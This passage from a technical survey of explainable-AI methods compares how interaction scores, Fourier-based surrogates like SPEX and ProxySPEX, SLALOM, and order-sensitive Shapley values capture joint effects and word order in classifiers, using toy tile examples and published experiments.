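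A figure with a red triangle, a blue triangle and two yellow circles satisfies this rule, but it also satisfies two incorrect hypotheses that Müller and Holzinger discuss. One is too general, requiring only two pairs with matching shapes. The other is too specific, requiring two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour. The rule and both hypotheses refer to all four objects, so a map that highlights every object equally fits each of them. More precise scores would not help, because a score for each object doesn't show which objects form a pair or which properties have to match.

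Other rules depend on counts, such as having more yellow objects than circles, or on something being absent. In one published challenge, small objects form a large shape, and a large triangle, for example, must not contain any small triangles. When a figure satisfies that condition, there is no small triangle for an explanation to highlight.

Müller and Holzinger therefore ask for explanations in the form of statements, which one can test on new figures. If $K_h$ is the set of figures that satisfy a hypothesis and $K$ is the set that satisfy the true rule, the hypothesis is wrong on

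$$(K_h \setminus K) \cup (K \setminus K_h).$$

The first part contains figures that the hypothesis wrongly accepts, and the second contains figures that it wrongly rejects. For example, "both tiles are present" describes B perfectly but is wrong about C on 9 of the 12 complete tile images, although B and C have the same Shapley values on red-blue-empty-empty.

An explanation that matches the true rule can still be wrong about a trained network. If every training figure that satisfies a more general rule also satisfies the true one, a network can learn the more general rule and still classify every training figure correctly. Checking the explanation therefore requires comparing it with the network's outputs, especially on figures that almost satisfy the true rule.

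## Explanations that score combinations of parts

An explanation that gives each part a single score cannot represent a joint effect of two parts, which is why AND and OR receive the same scores. Several methods therefore also score pairs or larger groups.

### A score for each pair

The second difference $\Delta$ measures the interaction of two parts in one context. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all contexts:

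$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),$$

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The fraction works much as it does in the Shapley value. If we join parts $i$ and $j$ into a single part and add it and the other parts to the baseline in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before the joined pair.

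With two parts, the only context is the empty set, so the index is $\Delta$. The table gives the scores at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Function | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Score of each part | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

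A positive pair score means the two parts add more together than separately, and a negative one means they add less. Each single score includes half of the pair score, so subtracting that half leaves the part's own effect. For two parts, the scores and the baseline output therefore determine the classifier's output with neither part, either one alone, or both.

On red-blue-empty-empty, the pair score of the tiles is 0 for A and D and 1 for B and C. A user can now tell A from B, but still can't tell B from C, because the index uses only masked images.

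With three parts, averaging over contexts loses information again. In the cat classifier that requires an ear, a nose and fur, each part scores 1/3 and each pair scores 0.5, the average of its second differences with and without the third part. A classifier that adds 0.5 for every pair present and subtracts 1/6 for every part present has the same six scores, but it outputs 1/6 for an ear and a nose without fur, while the cat classifier outputs 0. Distinguishing the two classifiers requires a score for the group of three.

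### Showing only the large interactions

A user may not want a score for every pair. Gosiewska and Biecek's *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) introduced iBreakDown, which shows an interaction only where it is large. The method starts from the model's average output and sets the features to their values in the case at hand, one after another. Each bar in the chart shows the change in output at one step. Before drawing the chart, iBreakDown compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects. If the difference is large, the two features share a bar. A chart that started from an empty row would have two bars of 0.5 for A and a single bar of 1, labelled "red and blue", for B.

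About 71% of the explanations in Gosiewska and Biecek's tests contained interactions, but the method also reported some in additive models. Those reports are not necessarily mistakes. The spam filter, for example, is additive in its logit but not in its probability, so a method that explains the probability would be right to report an interaction. Still, it is safer to treat the 71% as the share of charts with a joint bar than as the share of predictions that depend on an interaction.

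Checking reported interactions requires a model whose interactions are known. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema trained networks to classify strings from small formal languages perfectly. In a language of nested brackets, for example, each closing bracket has to match one particular opening bracket, so those two symbols should interact. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only in certain configurations. For an ordinary language model, there is no known grammar that can show which configuration to trust.

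Finding the right pair also doesn't reveal the classifier's rule. One of Lu and Datta's three networks looked for equal symbols in the first two places, another in neighbouring places and the third anywhere. If the only matching symbols in a sequence are the first two, exact versions of all three networks would give that pair a score of 1 and every other pair 0.

### Too many groups to test

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts.

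| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of one to five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 21,699 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 79 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8.3 trillion |

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note that existing methods for scoring interactions work only up to about 20 parts. A film review can easily have 400 words, and scoring each word separately misrepresents its negations. In "Her acting never fails to impress", attribution methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the two together. Masking only "never" turns the classifier's prediction negative.

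SPEX starts by rewriting the output on masked inputs as a sum over groups $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T).$$

This is a Fourier transform for functions of present and absent parts. $S$ is the set of parts present. A group $T$ contributes $F(T)$ if an even number of its parts are present and $-F(T)$ if an odd number are. For AND, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each input and 1/4 for the pair. When both inputs are present, all four contributions are 1/4 and add up to 1; otherwise they cancel.

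For two parts, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of its interaction score. The coefficients also show how much a surrogate misses. If all masks are equally likely, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty group's. AND has three such coefficients of equal size, and a linear surrogate can use only two of them, so the surrogate's $R^2$ was 2/3. For XOR it was 0, because XOR has only the pair coefficient. Keeping the largest coefficients therefore gives the best possible fit for that number of terms.

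Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups. To find them without testing every group, SPEX chooses masks so that simple calculations on the outputs give sums of many coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, most of these sums contain at most one of them. SPEX then shifts the masks in a planned way. Each shift either flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which parts are in its group, so the pattern of flips identifies the group. With an error-correcting code, SPEX can identify the group even when some signs are wrong.

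The number of queries SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. For groups of up to five parts, it needs about 20,000 queries for 100 parts and, at the same settings, about 30,000 for 1,000 parts, although 1,000 parts form about a hundred times as many pairs.

On long inputs, SPEX reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the interactions it found also matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary. That result is harder to interpret because a model may not use the same sentences as people.

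### Fewer queries through decision trees

Twenty thousand queries for one explanation is still expensive with a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by exploiting a regularity in the interactions that SPEX had found. When a group of parts had a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually did too. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random masks and record the target model's output for each.
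2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the outputs from the masks.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which requires no further queries, and keep the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients to the recorded outputs if this improves the predictions.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, but total running time fell only to about a third and a fifth of SPEX's, respectively. Butler and colleagues set the number of masks at 2 to 8 times $n \log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of parts.

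| Task | Parts | Number of parts | Queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 | about 4,100 to 36,900 |
| Questions about paragraphs (DROP) | Words | 256–512 | about 4,100 to 36,900 |
| Questions across articles (HotpotQA) | Sentences | 64–128 | about 770 to 7,200 |
| Images with captions (MS-COCO) | Patches and words | 60–85 | about 710 to 4,400 |

Across the four tasks, ProxySPEX had an $R^2$ about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO, a linear surrogate that keeps only some of the parts. LASSO stopped improving as the number of queries grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as one would expect if LASSO's remaining error came from interactions. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of queries.

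Butler and colleagues checked the regularity on 20 samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks. When they dropped one part from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the remaining group also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. XOR breaks this pattern because the pair has a large coefficient but each input's own coefficient is zero. XOR is also hard for decision trees because they grow one split at a time, and splitting on either input alone improves nothing. With hundreds of other words to split on, the trees could easily miss such a pair. The check can't rule out such misses on other tasks.

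The fidelity figures were also measured on heavily altered inputs. A random mask removes about half of the parts, so a high $R^2$ on film reviews means that the surrogate predicts the classifier's output well when about half the words are missing. A user who wants to know the effect of deleting two words needs a separate test. The choice of masks may also explain why Kang and colleagues found an $R^2$ below 0 for Shapley values, which is worse than always predicting the average output, because Shapley values come from a fit that gives most weight to nearly complete and nearly empty inputs.

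### Why attention has trouble with sums

The sparse methods start from scores for single parts and add corrections. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that a sum over words is the wrong starting point for transformers because a transformer cannot compute one.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention mechanism computes a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$ for each token, then passes on the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{v}_j$. The weights come from a softmax, a formula that makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Now give the network $k$ copies of the same token. All copies have the same list $\mathbf{v}$ and the same raw attention score $a$, so the average is

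$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{a}}{k\,e^{a}}\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}.$$

The rest of the network receives the same input however many times "perfect" is repeated, so it gives the same output for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect". An additive model would add the weight of "perfect" for each copy, so it can match the network only if the additional copies have a weight of zero.

Adding more layers doesn't help, because each layer gives identical tokens identical outputs. Letting a word's weight in the additive model depend on its position doesn't help either. The only additive functions left are constants and functions of the first token alone.

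The proof leaves out positional embeddings, numbers that practical transformers add to each token to mark its place. These embeddings make the copies differ, so the network could count them. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that there are far more sequences than layers of a realistic size can represent. This reply rests on plausibility, and a network need not memorise sequences to compute a sum, since a sum is an average multiplied by the number of tokens.

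BERT has another way around the proof because it puts a special token in front of every text. When attention is spread equally over all tokens, this token has a weight of $1/(k+1)$, from which later layers could in principle recover $k$.

The proof also relies on texts of different lengths, so it does not apply to a row of four cells. In that row, if a red or blue tile has the value 2, an empty cell has the value 0 and all cells get equal attention, the average equals A's output on every image. The result concerns deleting words more than replacing them with a mask token, because replacement keeps the length fixed.

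### SLALOM's two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate with the same form as the attention step. SLALOM (the "softmax-linked additive log odds model") gives each token $\tau$ a value $v(\tau)$ and an importance $s(\tau)$. For a text $t$, it predicts the log-odds

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i(t)\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i(t) = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's value is the output for that token alone, and its importance determines how strongly that value counts when the token appears with others. Adding the same constant to every importance does not change the output, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances.

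Outputs from a small BERT model show how SLALOM differs from an additive surrogate. The model's output was 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". An additive model with separate weights for each position must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in the second position, because adding a second "perfect" did not change the output. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM, with values of 2.5 and −2.6 and equal importances, predicts −0.05.

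If a model has exactly this form, $2m-1$ queries recover all the scores of a vocabulary of $m$ tokens. Each token alone reveals its value. Each pair $\tau, \theta$ with different values then reveals a difference in importance:

$$s(\tau) - s(\theta) = \log\frac{g}{1-g}, \qquad g = \frac{F([\tau,\theta]) - v(\theta)}{v(\tau) - v(\theta)}.$$

This procedure is numerically unstable for real models, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to 5,000 outputs instead. One version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, so each query takes little compute. The other is designed for fidelity and deletes up to five tokens at a time.

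The experiments tested the theory on unmodified transformers, with positional embeddings, using artificial reviews of about 15 words. Each of the ten words in the vocabulary had a fixed weight, from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect", and the log-odds of a positive label were the sum of the weights of the words in the review. As "perfect" was repeated more times in the test input, the outputs of ordinary fully connected networks followed the rising sum fairly well, while those of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 stayed almost constant.

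Reviews that consist of a single repeated word hardly ever occur in such training data, so the test alone could reflect behaviour on strange inputs. The next comparison is more convincing because it uses new, ordinary reviews. The table shows the mean squared error between each surrogate's predictions and the transformer's outputs.

| Transformer | Linear surrogate | Additive surrogate with positions | SLALOM |
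|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.263 | 0.433 | 0.073 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.446 | 0.514 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.203 | 0.488 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.257 | 0.544 | 0.203 |

SLALOM fitted best in every case, by a wide margin for BERT and a narrow one for GPT-2. The surrogate with positions can express everything the linear one can, so its larger errors must come from the difficulty of fitting 300 weights.

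### What a weighted average can express

SLALOM assigns its scores to tokens regardless of where they stand, so it is an orderless model and can't represent C or D.

It allows interactions, but only those that a weighted average produces. It can approximate OR as closely as one likes by giving both tiles the value 1 and the empty cells the value 0 with very low importance. It can't reproduce B's scores, although B also ignores order. B outputs 0 for an empty row and for either tile alone, which forces all the values to be 0, so the weighted average for both tiles is 0 too. With four cells, a threshold between 0.5 and 1 on A's output would still reproduce B's decisions. If masking deletes a tile and its cell, the threshold fails too when only the two tiles are left, because the average for both lies between the values of each alone.

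SLALOM handles negation no better than an additive model does, because "not" would need a negative value to reverse "good" and a positive one to reverse "bad". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

### How well SLALOM predicts deletions

On real film reviews, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict how the classifier's output would change. The high-fidelity version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) adapted to transformers. LIME, Shapley values and LRP performed about equally well, which may be roughly the best that single scores can do here. Some of SLALOM's advantage may come from the choice of neighbourhood. This version is fitted to texts with few tokens removed, like those in the test, whereas KernelSHAP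 is also fitted to nearly empty texts.

SLALOM's advantage over Shapley values disappeared in a more common benchmark, which adds or removes words in order of their scores and tracks the output. Both methods had an average error of 0.032 across three transformers, compared with 0.041 for LRP and 0.094 for LIME. SLALOM was slightly better on BERT and DistilBERT, and Shapley values were better on GPT-2. The benchmark uses only the ranking of the words, so SLALOM has to combine its two scores into one.

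Collapsing them is not straightforward. When SLALOM's input loses a little of token $i$, the output changes at the rate

$$\alpha_i(t)\,\big(v(t_i) - F(t)\big).$$

A word therefore raises the output only if its value is above the current output. If "perfect" has the value 1.5 and "good" has 0.6, with equal importance, then "perfect" alone gives 1.5, and adding the positive word "good" lowers the output to 1.05. Leemann and colleagues rank words by $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$, which leaves out $F(t)$ and would count "good" as a positive contribution. That score may suit the benchmark but discards the dependence on context that the second score was meant to express.

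With 5,000 samples, the high-fidelity version of SLALOM took 3.8 seconds per explanation, about the same as LIME and a third as long as KernelSHAP. A linear surrogate would still be the better choice on a row of tiles, or for any classifier known to add up its inputs. Leemann and colleagues recommend SLALOM only for models with attention-like behaviour.

### Pairs of letters in DNA

Pair scores are especially useful where a laboratory can test them. Biologists train neural networks to predict how strongly a stretch of DNA switches on a gene. Proteins bind to short patterns in the DNA, called motifs, and the effect of one motif can depend on another. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduced SQUID, a method for studying such networks. SQUID makes many randomly mutated copies of a DNA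 sequence, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a surrogate model to these predictions. The surrogate can be additive or can include a term for every pair of letters at two positions.

SQUID also fits a curve that converts the surrogate's total into the prediction. Without this curve, two motifs that contribute separately would seem to interact whenever the output levels off, just as the words in the spam filter seem to interact on the probability scale. Compared with established attribution methods, SQUID found motifs that were more consistent across the genome, and it better predicted the effects of single-letter changes.

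A biologist can check a reported interaction by mutating each site alone and then both together. With the unmutated sequence, this gives the four measurements needed for a second difference. The experiment tests both the network and the explanation, so if the prediction fails, either could be wrong. Because the mutations replace letters in place, the pair terms apply to particular positions and do not predict what would happen if a motif moved.

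### Three-way XOR and the limits of a single number

Researchers often read a positive pair score as synergy, where parts are more informative together, and a negative one as redundancy, where they supply the same information. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues that no single signed score can separate these two effects from a part's unique contribution. Its proof uses three-input XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. When all input values are equally likely in the background, only the complete triplet is informative, so the second difference for two inputs is 0 without the third and ±1/2 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages these values and gives each pair ±1/4, which the paper describes as distorting the three-way effect. Other indices give each pair exactly 0, which it describes as erasing the effect.

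As a replacement, the paper measures how much adding part $i$ reduces the model's expected error in each context. Let $\pi_i$ be the reduction when no other part is present, $U_i$ the smallest reduction in any context and $L_i$ the largest. Redundancy and synergy are

$$R_i = \pi_i - U_i, \qquad S_i = L_i - \pi_i.$$

For three-way XOR with squared error, each input has $(U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1/2)$, which is pure synergy.

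Some of the premises are weaker than the conclusion suggests. The zero scores for pairs come from indices that also score groups of three. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, reports the effects of smaller groups separately and divides the rest among the largest groups it covers. If it covers triples, it gives every pair 0 and the triple ±1/2, which correctly describes XOR without losing information. The zeros also depend on the background, as a comparison at (1, 1, 1) shows.

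| Score for three-way XOR at (1, 1, 1) | All values equally likely | Baseline of (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 0 |
| Pair, Shapley–Taylor up to pairs | 1/6 | −2/3 |
| Pair, Shapley–Taylor up to triples | 0 | −2 |
| Triple, Shapley–Taylor up to triples | 1/2 | 4 |

With the fixed baseline, the results for the two kinds of index are reversed. This case supports the paper's conclusion better than the paper's own example does. The second difference for two inputs is −2 when the third is absent and 2 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, the same score an additive model would receive, so one number per pair cannot show that an interaction changes sign with the context.

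The comparison also changes both the type of score and the quantity being explained, since the pair scores explain the model's output while the three-part profile explains its error. The sign of the ±1/4 follows the output, so reading it as synergy or redundancy would be misleading. Applying the same index to the reduction in error gives every pair a score of +1/4 on every input, which removes the misleading sign without requiring three numbers.

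The profile also doesn't identify the interaction. Each input of an ordinary two-way XOR has the same profile, $(0, 0, 1/2)$, so a user can't tell from one part's profile whether that part interacts with one other part or two. The method's additional scores for pairs help with this.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* restricts its impossibility theorem to cases like three-way XOR, where the only effect is among three or more parts. Its experiments on trained networks are less clear than the theorem. On three-way XOR, the new scores were about 411 times as large as the Shapley interaction index, whereas the exact values, 1/2 and 1/4, would give a ratio of 2. One possible cause is that positive and negative pair scores nearly cancelled when averaged over inputs. The method also had trouble measuring redundancy, one of the three effects it is meant to separate. On artificial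 data with known roles, its estimates had a correlation with the truth of 0.98 for the uniqueness of each feature and 0.91 for the synergy of each pair, but only 0.19 for the redundancy of features and 0.26 for that of pairs.

### The cost in readability

People can read a heat map at a glance because it has one colour per part, but combinations have far more scores to take in. A 400-word review has 79,800 pairs of words. A pairwise surrogate for 100 positions of DNA has 79,200 terms, because there are 4,950 pairs of positions and each pair has 16 combinations of letters. Even ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to keep its fidelity, and Fourier coefficients are not easy to read. Few people would recognise AND in the numbers 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. The coefficients can be converted exactly into Shapley values or pair scores, but converting them to one score per part merges the interactions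 again.

SLALOM gives only two numbers per word, but readers have to remember that a word with a positive value can lower the output. iBreakDown's joint bars are probably the easiest to understand, although its cut-off hides smaller interactions.

A display that leaves out terms is a different surrogate from the one the researchers tested. If a method achieves its $R^2$ with 200 terms but the user sees only the ten largest, the display should report the $R^2$ of those ten.

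## Explanations that represent order and spatial relations

Pair scores separate A from B but not B from C, because they come from images in which every tile stays in its cell. An explanation can represent arrangement either with scores for places as well as parts, or with a relation such as "red directly left of blue".

### Words and places as separate players

The order-sensitive Shapley values that Lu and Datta proposed score places. A sequence of $n$ words becomes a game with $2n$ players. Each word has an occurrence player, which stands for the word being present, and an order player, which stands for the word being in its original place. Each player's score is its ordinary Shapley value in this larger game, where $v(S)$ is the average output when only the players in $S$ are present. To estimate $v(S)$, one takes the original sequence and repeats three steps:

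1. Replace each word whose occurrence player is missing with a mask or a random word.
2. Reshuffle the words whose order players are missing.
3. Run the classifier on the result and record the output.

The second step has two versions. In the absolute version, words whose order players are present stay where they were, and the others swap positions among themselves. In the relative version, those words keep their order and spacing but can move along the sequence together. Suppose that in red-blue-empty-empty the order players of the two tiles are present and those of the two empty cells are missing. The absolute version leaves the image unchanged, so C and D both output 1. The relative version moves the red-blue pair to each of its three possible positions equally often, so C still outputs 1 but D's average falls to 1/3.

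The full calculation with the absolute version and an empty row as the baseline gives the following scores.

| Classifier | Red occurs | Blue occurs | Red's place | Blue's place | Places of both empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| D | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.081 |

C and D now differ from A and B, whose place scores are all 0. The places of the empty cells get some credit because fixing them leaves a displaced tile fewer wrong cells to land in. The method can't distinguish A from B because it still gives each player a single score. It distinguishes C from D only by the size of the scores, and few users would guess from 0.071 and 0.110 that one classifier compares the tiles and the other checks their cells.

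### The duplicate-symbol networks

Ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for all three of Lu and Datta's networks on sequences that begin with a duplicate, crediting only the first two symbols. Order-sensitive values distinguished the networks.

| The network looks for equal symbols | Absolute version credits | Relative version credits |
|---|---|---|
| In the first two places | The first two symbols and their places | The first two symbols and all eight places |
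| In neighbouring places | The first two symbols and their places | The first two symbols and their places |
| Anywhere | The first two symbols | The first two symbols |

In the first row, the relative version spreads the credit because moving almost any symbol shifts the duplicate away from the start. Comparing the two versions shows whether a network depends on the duplicate being at the start or only on the two symbols being next to each other.

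Lu and Datta repeated the test on an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and on a transformer, using five random seeds for each. They correlated the explanations with the known answer, which for the first task is 1 for the first two symbols and their places and 0 for everything else.

| Explanation | LSTM, symbols and places | Transformer, symbols and places | Transformer, symbols only |
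|---|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive, absolute | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Order-sensitive, relative | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Gradient | – | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | – | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, shuffled baseline | – | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The average correlation of 0.76 makes ordinary Shapley values look better than they are, because they can reach it without containing any information about position. Ordinary values have no scores for positions, and Lu and Datta counted these missing scores as 0. Under that rule, a perfect set of ordinary values has a correlation of about 0.65 on each of the two tasks that depend on position and 1 on the third, for an average of 0.77.

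The gradient methods could be applied only to the transformer, which adds a separate position embedding to each symbol. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.61. Lu and Datta suggest that slightly changing a position embedding isn't the same as removing a symbol's position, and that the blends used by integrated gradients may not correspond to any valid sequence. The shuffled baseline, which averages over many random orders, converged slowly.

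### Two repairs that look alike

Lu and Datta then applied the method to BERT and related models. These models date from 2018 and 2019, so the findings may not hold for current language models.

The first task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. HANS is a test set designed to detect models that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", although both sentences use the same words. A standard BERT classifier was right on fewer than 20% of the HANS pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second.

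Lu and Datta compared this classifier with two repaired versions. The first had been trained on additional pairs in which the second sentence was an inverted copy of the first and did not follow from it. The second had been retrained on examples that a bag-of-words model could not learn. On the doctors-and-lawyers template, the two repaired models had identical ordinary Shapley values, which would suggest that both repairs had worked in the same way. But their order-sensitive values differed. The scores for positions stayed about the same after the first repair and nearly doubled after the second.

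The table shows the scores summed over all words or all places and averaged over the templates in which the first sentence does not imply the second. Positive scores favour "implies", so negative scores favour the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy on HANS | Words | Places | Accuracy on identical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 1.01 | −0.60 | 100% |
| Trained on inverted copies | 67% | 0.36 | −0.58 | 64% |
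| Retrained on hard examples | 72% | 0.37 | −0.69 | 94% |

The last column shows a new check that these scores prompted. If the first repair had only trained the model to discount shared words, the model should make errors when the two sentences are identical. It misclassified about a third of these pairs, predicting that a sentence does not imply itself. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the scores alone, because Lu and Datta used the scores to predict an error and then found it.

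The second repair was also only partly successful. On templates where the first sentence implies the second, the scores for places averaged −0.09 for the first repaired model and −0.22 for the second. Word order therefore pushed both models towards the wrong answer, and the second more strongly.

### Negation and agreement

For film reviews, the scores for word positions explain why "good not gonna lie" confused BERT and DistilBERT. In all four models that Lu and Datta tested, the positions of "not" and "bad" in "not bad" had substantial scores. The positions in "not good" had much lower scores, which were negligible for BERT and DistilBERT. A model can label "not good" correctly without determining what "not" applies to, because "not" already counts as negative, but it can't do the same for "not bad". Lu and Datta designed their misleading phrases to exploit this weakness. RoBERTa and StructBERT,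 which had higher scores for the positions in "not good", made no errors on the positive reviews.

The test of subject-verb agreement compared two constructions, "the surgeons that owe the chef are short" and "the surgeons that the chef owes are short". The word "that" scored high for its position and almost zero for its occurrence, as expected, since it marks a boundary in the sentence but doesn't indicate singular or plural.

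The subject's position scored 0.09 to 0.12 higher in the absolute version than in the relative one for the first construction, but at most 0.04 higher for the second. All four language models therefore seemed to rely on the absolute position of "surgeons" in the text when processing the first construction. Consistent with this, they became less accurate on such sentences when a symbol added at the front shifted every word. For the second construction, the same change reduced only DistilBERT's accuracy, by 5 percentage points.

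### A score for every part in every position

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed explanation, a table with a row for each part and a column for each position. The entry $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ is the average change in output when part $i$ is added to the input at position $\ell$, with the other parts in random positions and some of them masked. The rows for the tile classifiers are as follows.

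| Classifier and tile | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, either tile | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C, red | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, blue | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| D, red | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, blue | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows D's rule directly. For C, it shows only that red is useless in the last cell and blue is useless in the first. A classifier that accepts only red-empty-blue-empty, empty-red-empty-blue and empty-blue-red-empty has the same rows as C but rejects every image that C accepts. A table of positions therefore represents absolute position well but can't represent a relation between two parts.

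Hill and colleagues reduce each row to two numbers. The average over positions measures the importance of the part itself, and the slope of a line fitted to the row measures the importance of the part's position. The slope loses much of the information in the row. For D, the slope is −0.15 for red and −0.05 for blue, although each tile counts in exactly one cell. A part that counts only in the middle of a sequence has a slope of 0, the same as a part whose position is irrelevant.

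A game in which a player draws items from a pile illustrates the need for scores that account for order. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and 0 otherwise. A player who draws three hats before the bag scores nothing, and removing items can't change that, so every ordinary Shapley value is 0. Reordering the items shows that both the hats and the bag can contribute.

The main experiments used classifiers that take an intensive care patient's tests and treatments and predict whether the patient will die or stay at least three days. In one case, KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score. OrdShap attributed most of this score to timing, since a late test pointed to a longer stay. This is plausible because the test is routine, so a late one may indicate that the patient is still in hospital.

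Hill and colleagues also moved parts earlier or later, in the direction the slopes indicated. The probability of the predicted class generally rose or stayed level, while moving parts according to other methods' scores usually lowered it. The comparison favours OrdShap because the other scores were not designed to indicate which way to move a part. Moving sentences within film reviews made little difference under any method.

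### Relevance for position codes

Researchers can also look for position inside a transformer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, modified layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output backward through a network and divides it among the inputs. Earlier versions for transformers gave none of it to the codes that mark each token's position. If the network adds a position code $P_i$ to a token's embedding $E_i$, the new rule gives the position code a share of the relevance $R(z_i)$ that reaches their sum:

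$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Many newer models, including Llama, apply position codes inside every attention layer, so Bakish and colleagues collect the relevance separately in each layer.

The scores were tested by removing or restoring tokens in order of importance. On film reviews, the error measure for Llama 2 7B fell from 7.63 with the earlier method to 6.52 with the new one. Using only the relevance of the position codes gave 6.79. For image classifiers, the new maps matched the outlines of objects slightly better, and the share of correctly marked pixels rose by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

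Bakish and colleagues conclude that position codes carry relevance that earlier methods missed. They may be right, but their tests can't show whether the scores describe arrangement. Removing a token shows whether the token matters but not whether its position does, and an explanation can outline an object well without reflecting how the classifier used it. The method also adds the relevance of a token and of its position codes into one score, so a user can't tell from the heat map which of the two made the token important.

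*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measures the importance of each input position separately at each layer of a language model, by applying a method related to integrated gradients to the model's hidden states. This is well suited to testing whether a model generally favours recent words, for example, but like OrdShap's table, it scores individual positions and not relations between them.

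### Learning a rule from swapped regions

To state a relation, an explanation needs a richer language than a list of scores. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, extended an earlier method called LIME-Aleph, which combines LIME with Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The extended version explains one image in four steps:

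1. Run LIME and keep the $k$ regions with the highest positive scores.
2. Record the colour of each region and the spatial relations between them as logical facts, such as "region 1 is green" and "region 1 is left of region 2".
3. For each relation, swap the two regions and run the classifier on the new image. The image becomes a positive example if the probability of the class reaches a threshold, and otherwise a negative one.
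4. Give all the examples and their facts to Aleph.

Aleph picks a positive example and builds the most specific rule that covers it. It then looks for a more general rule that uses only some of the conditions and covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. It sets aside the examples that this rule covers and repeats the process on the rest. A rule might be that an image shows a stack if it contains two blocks and one is on the other.

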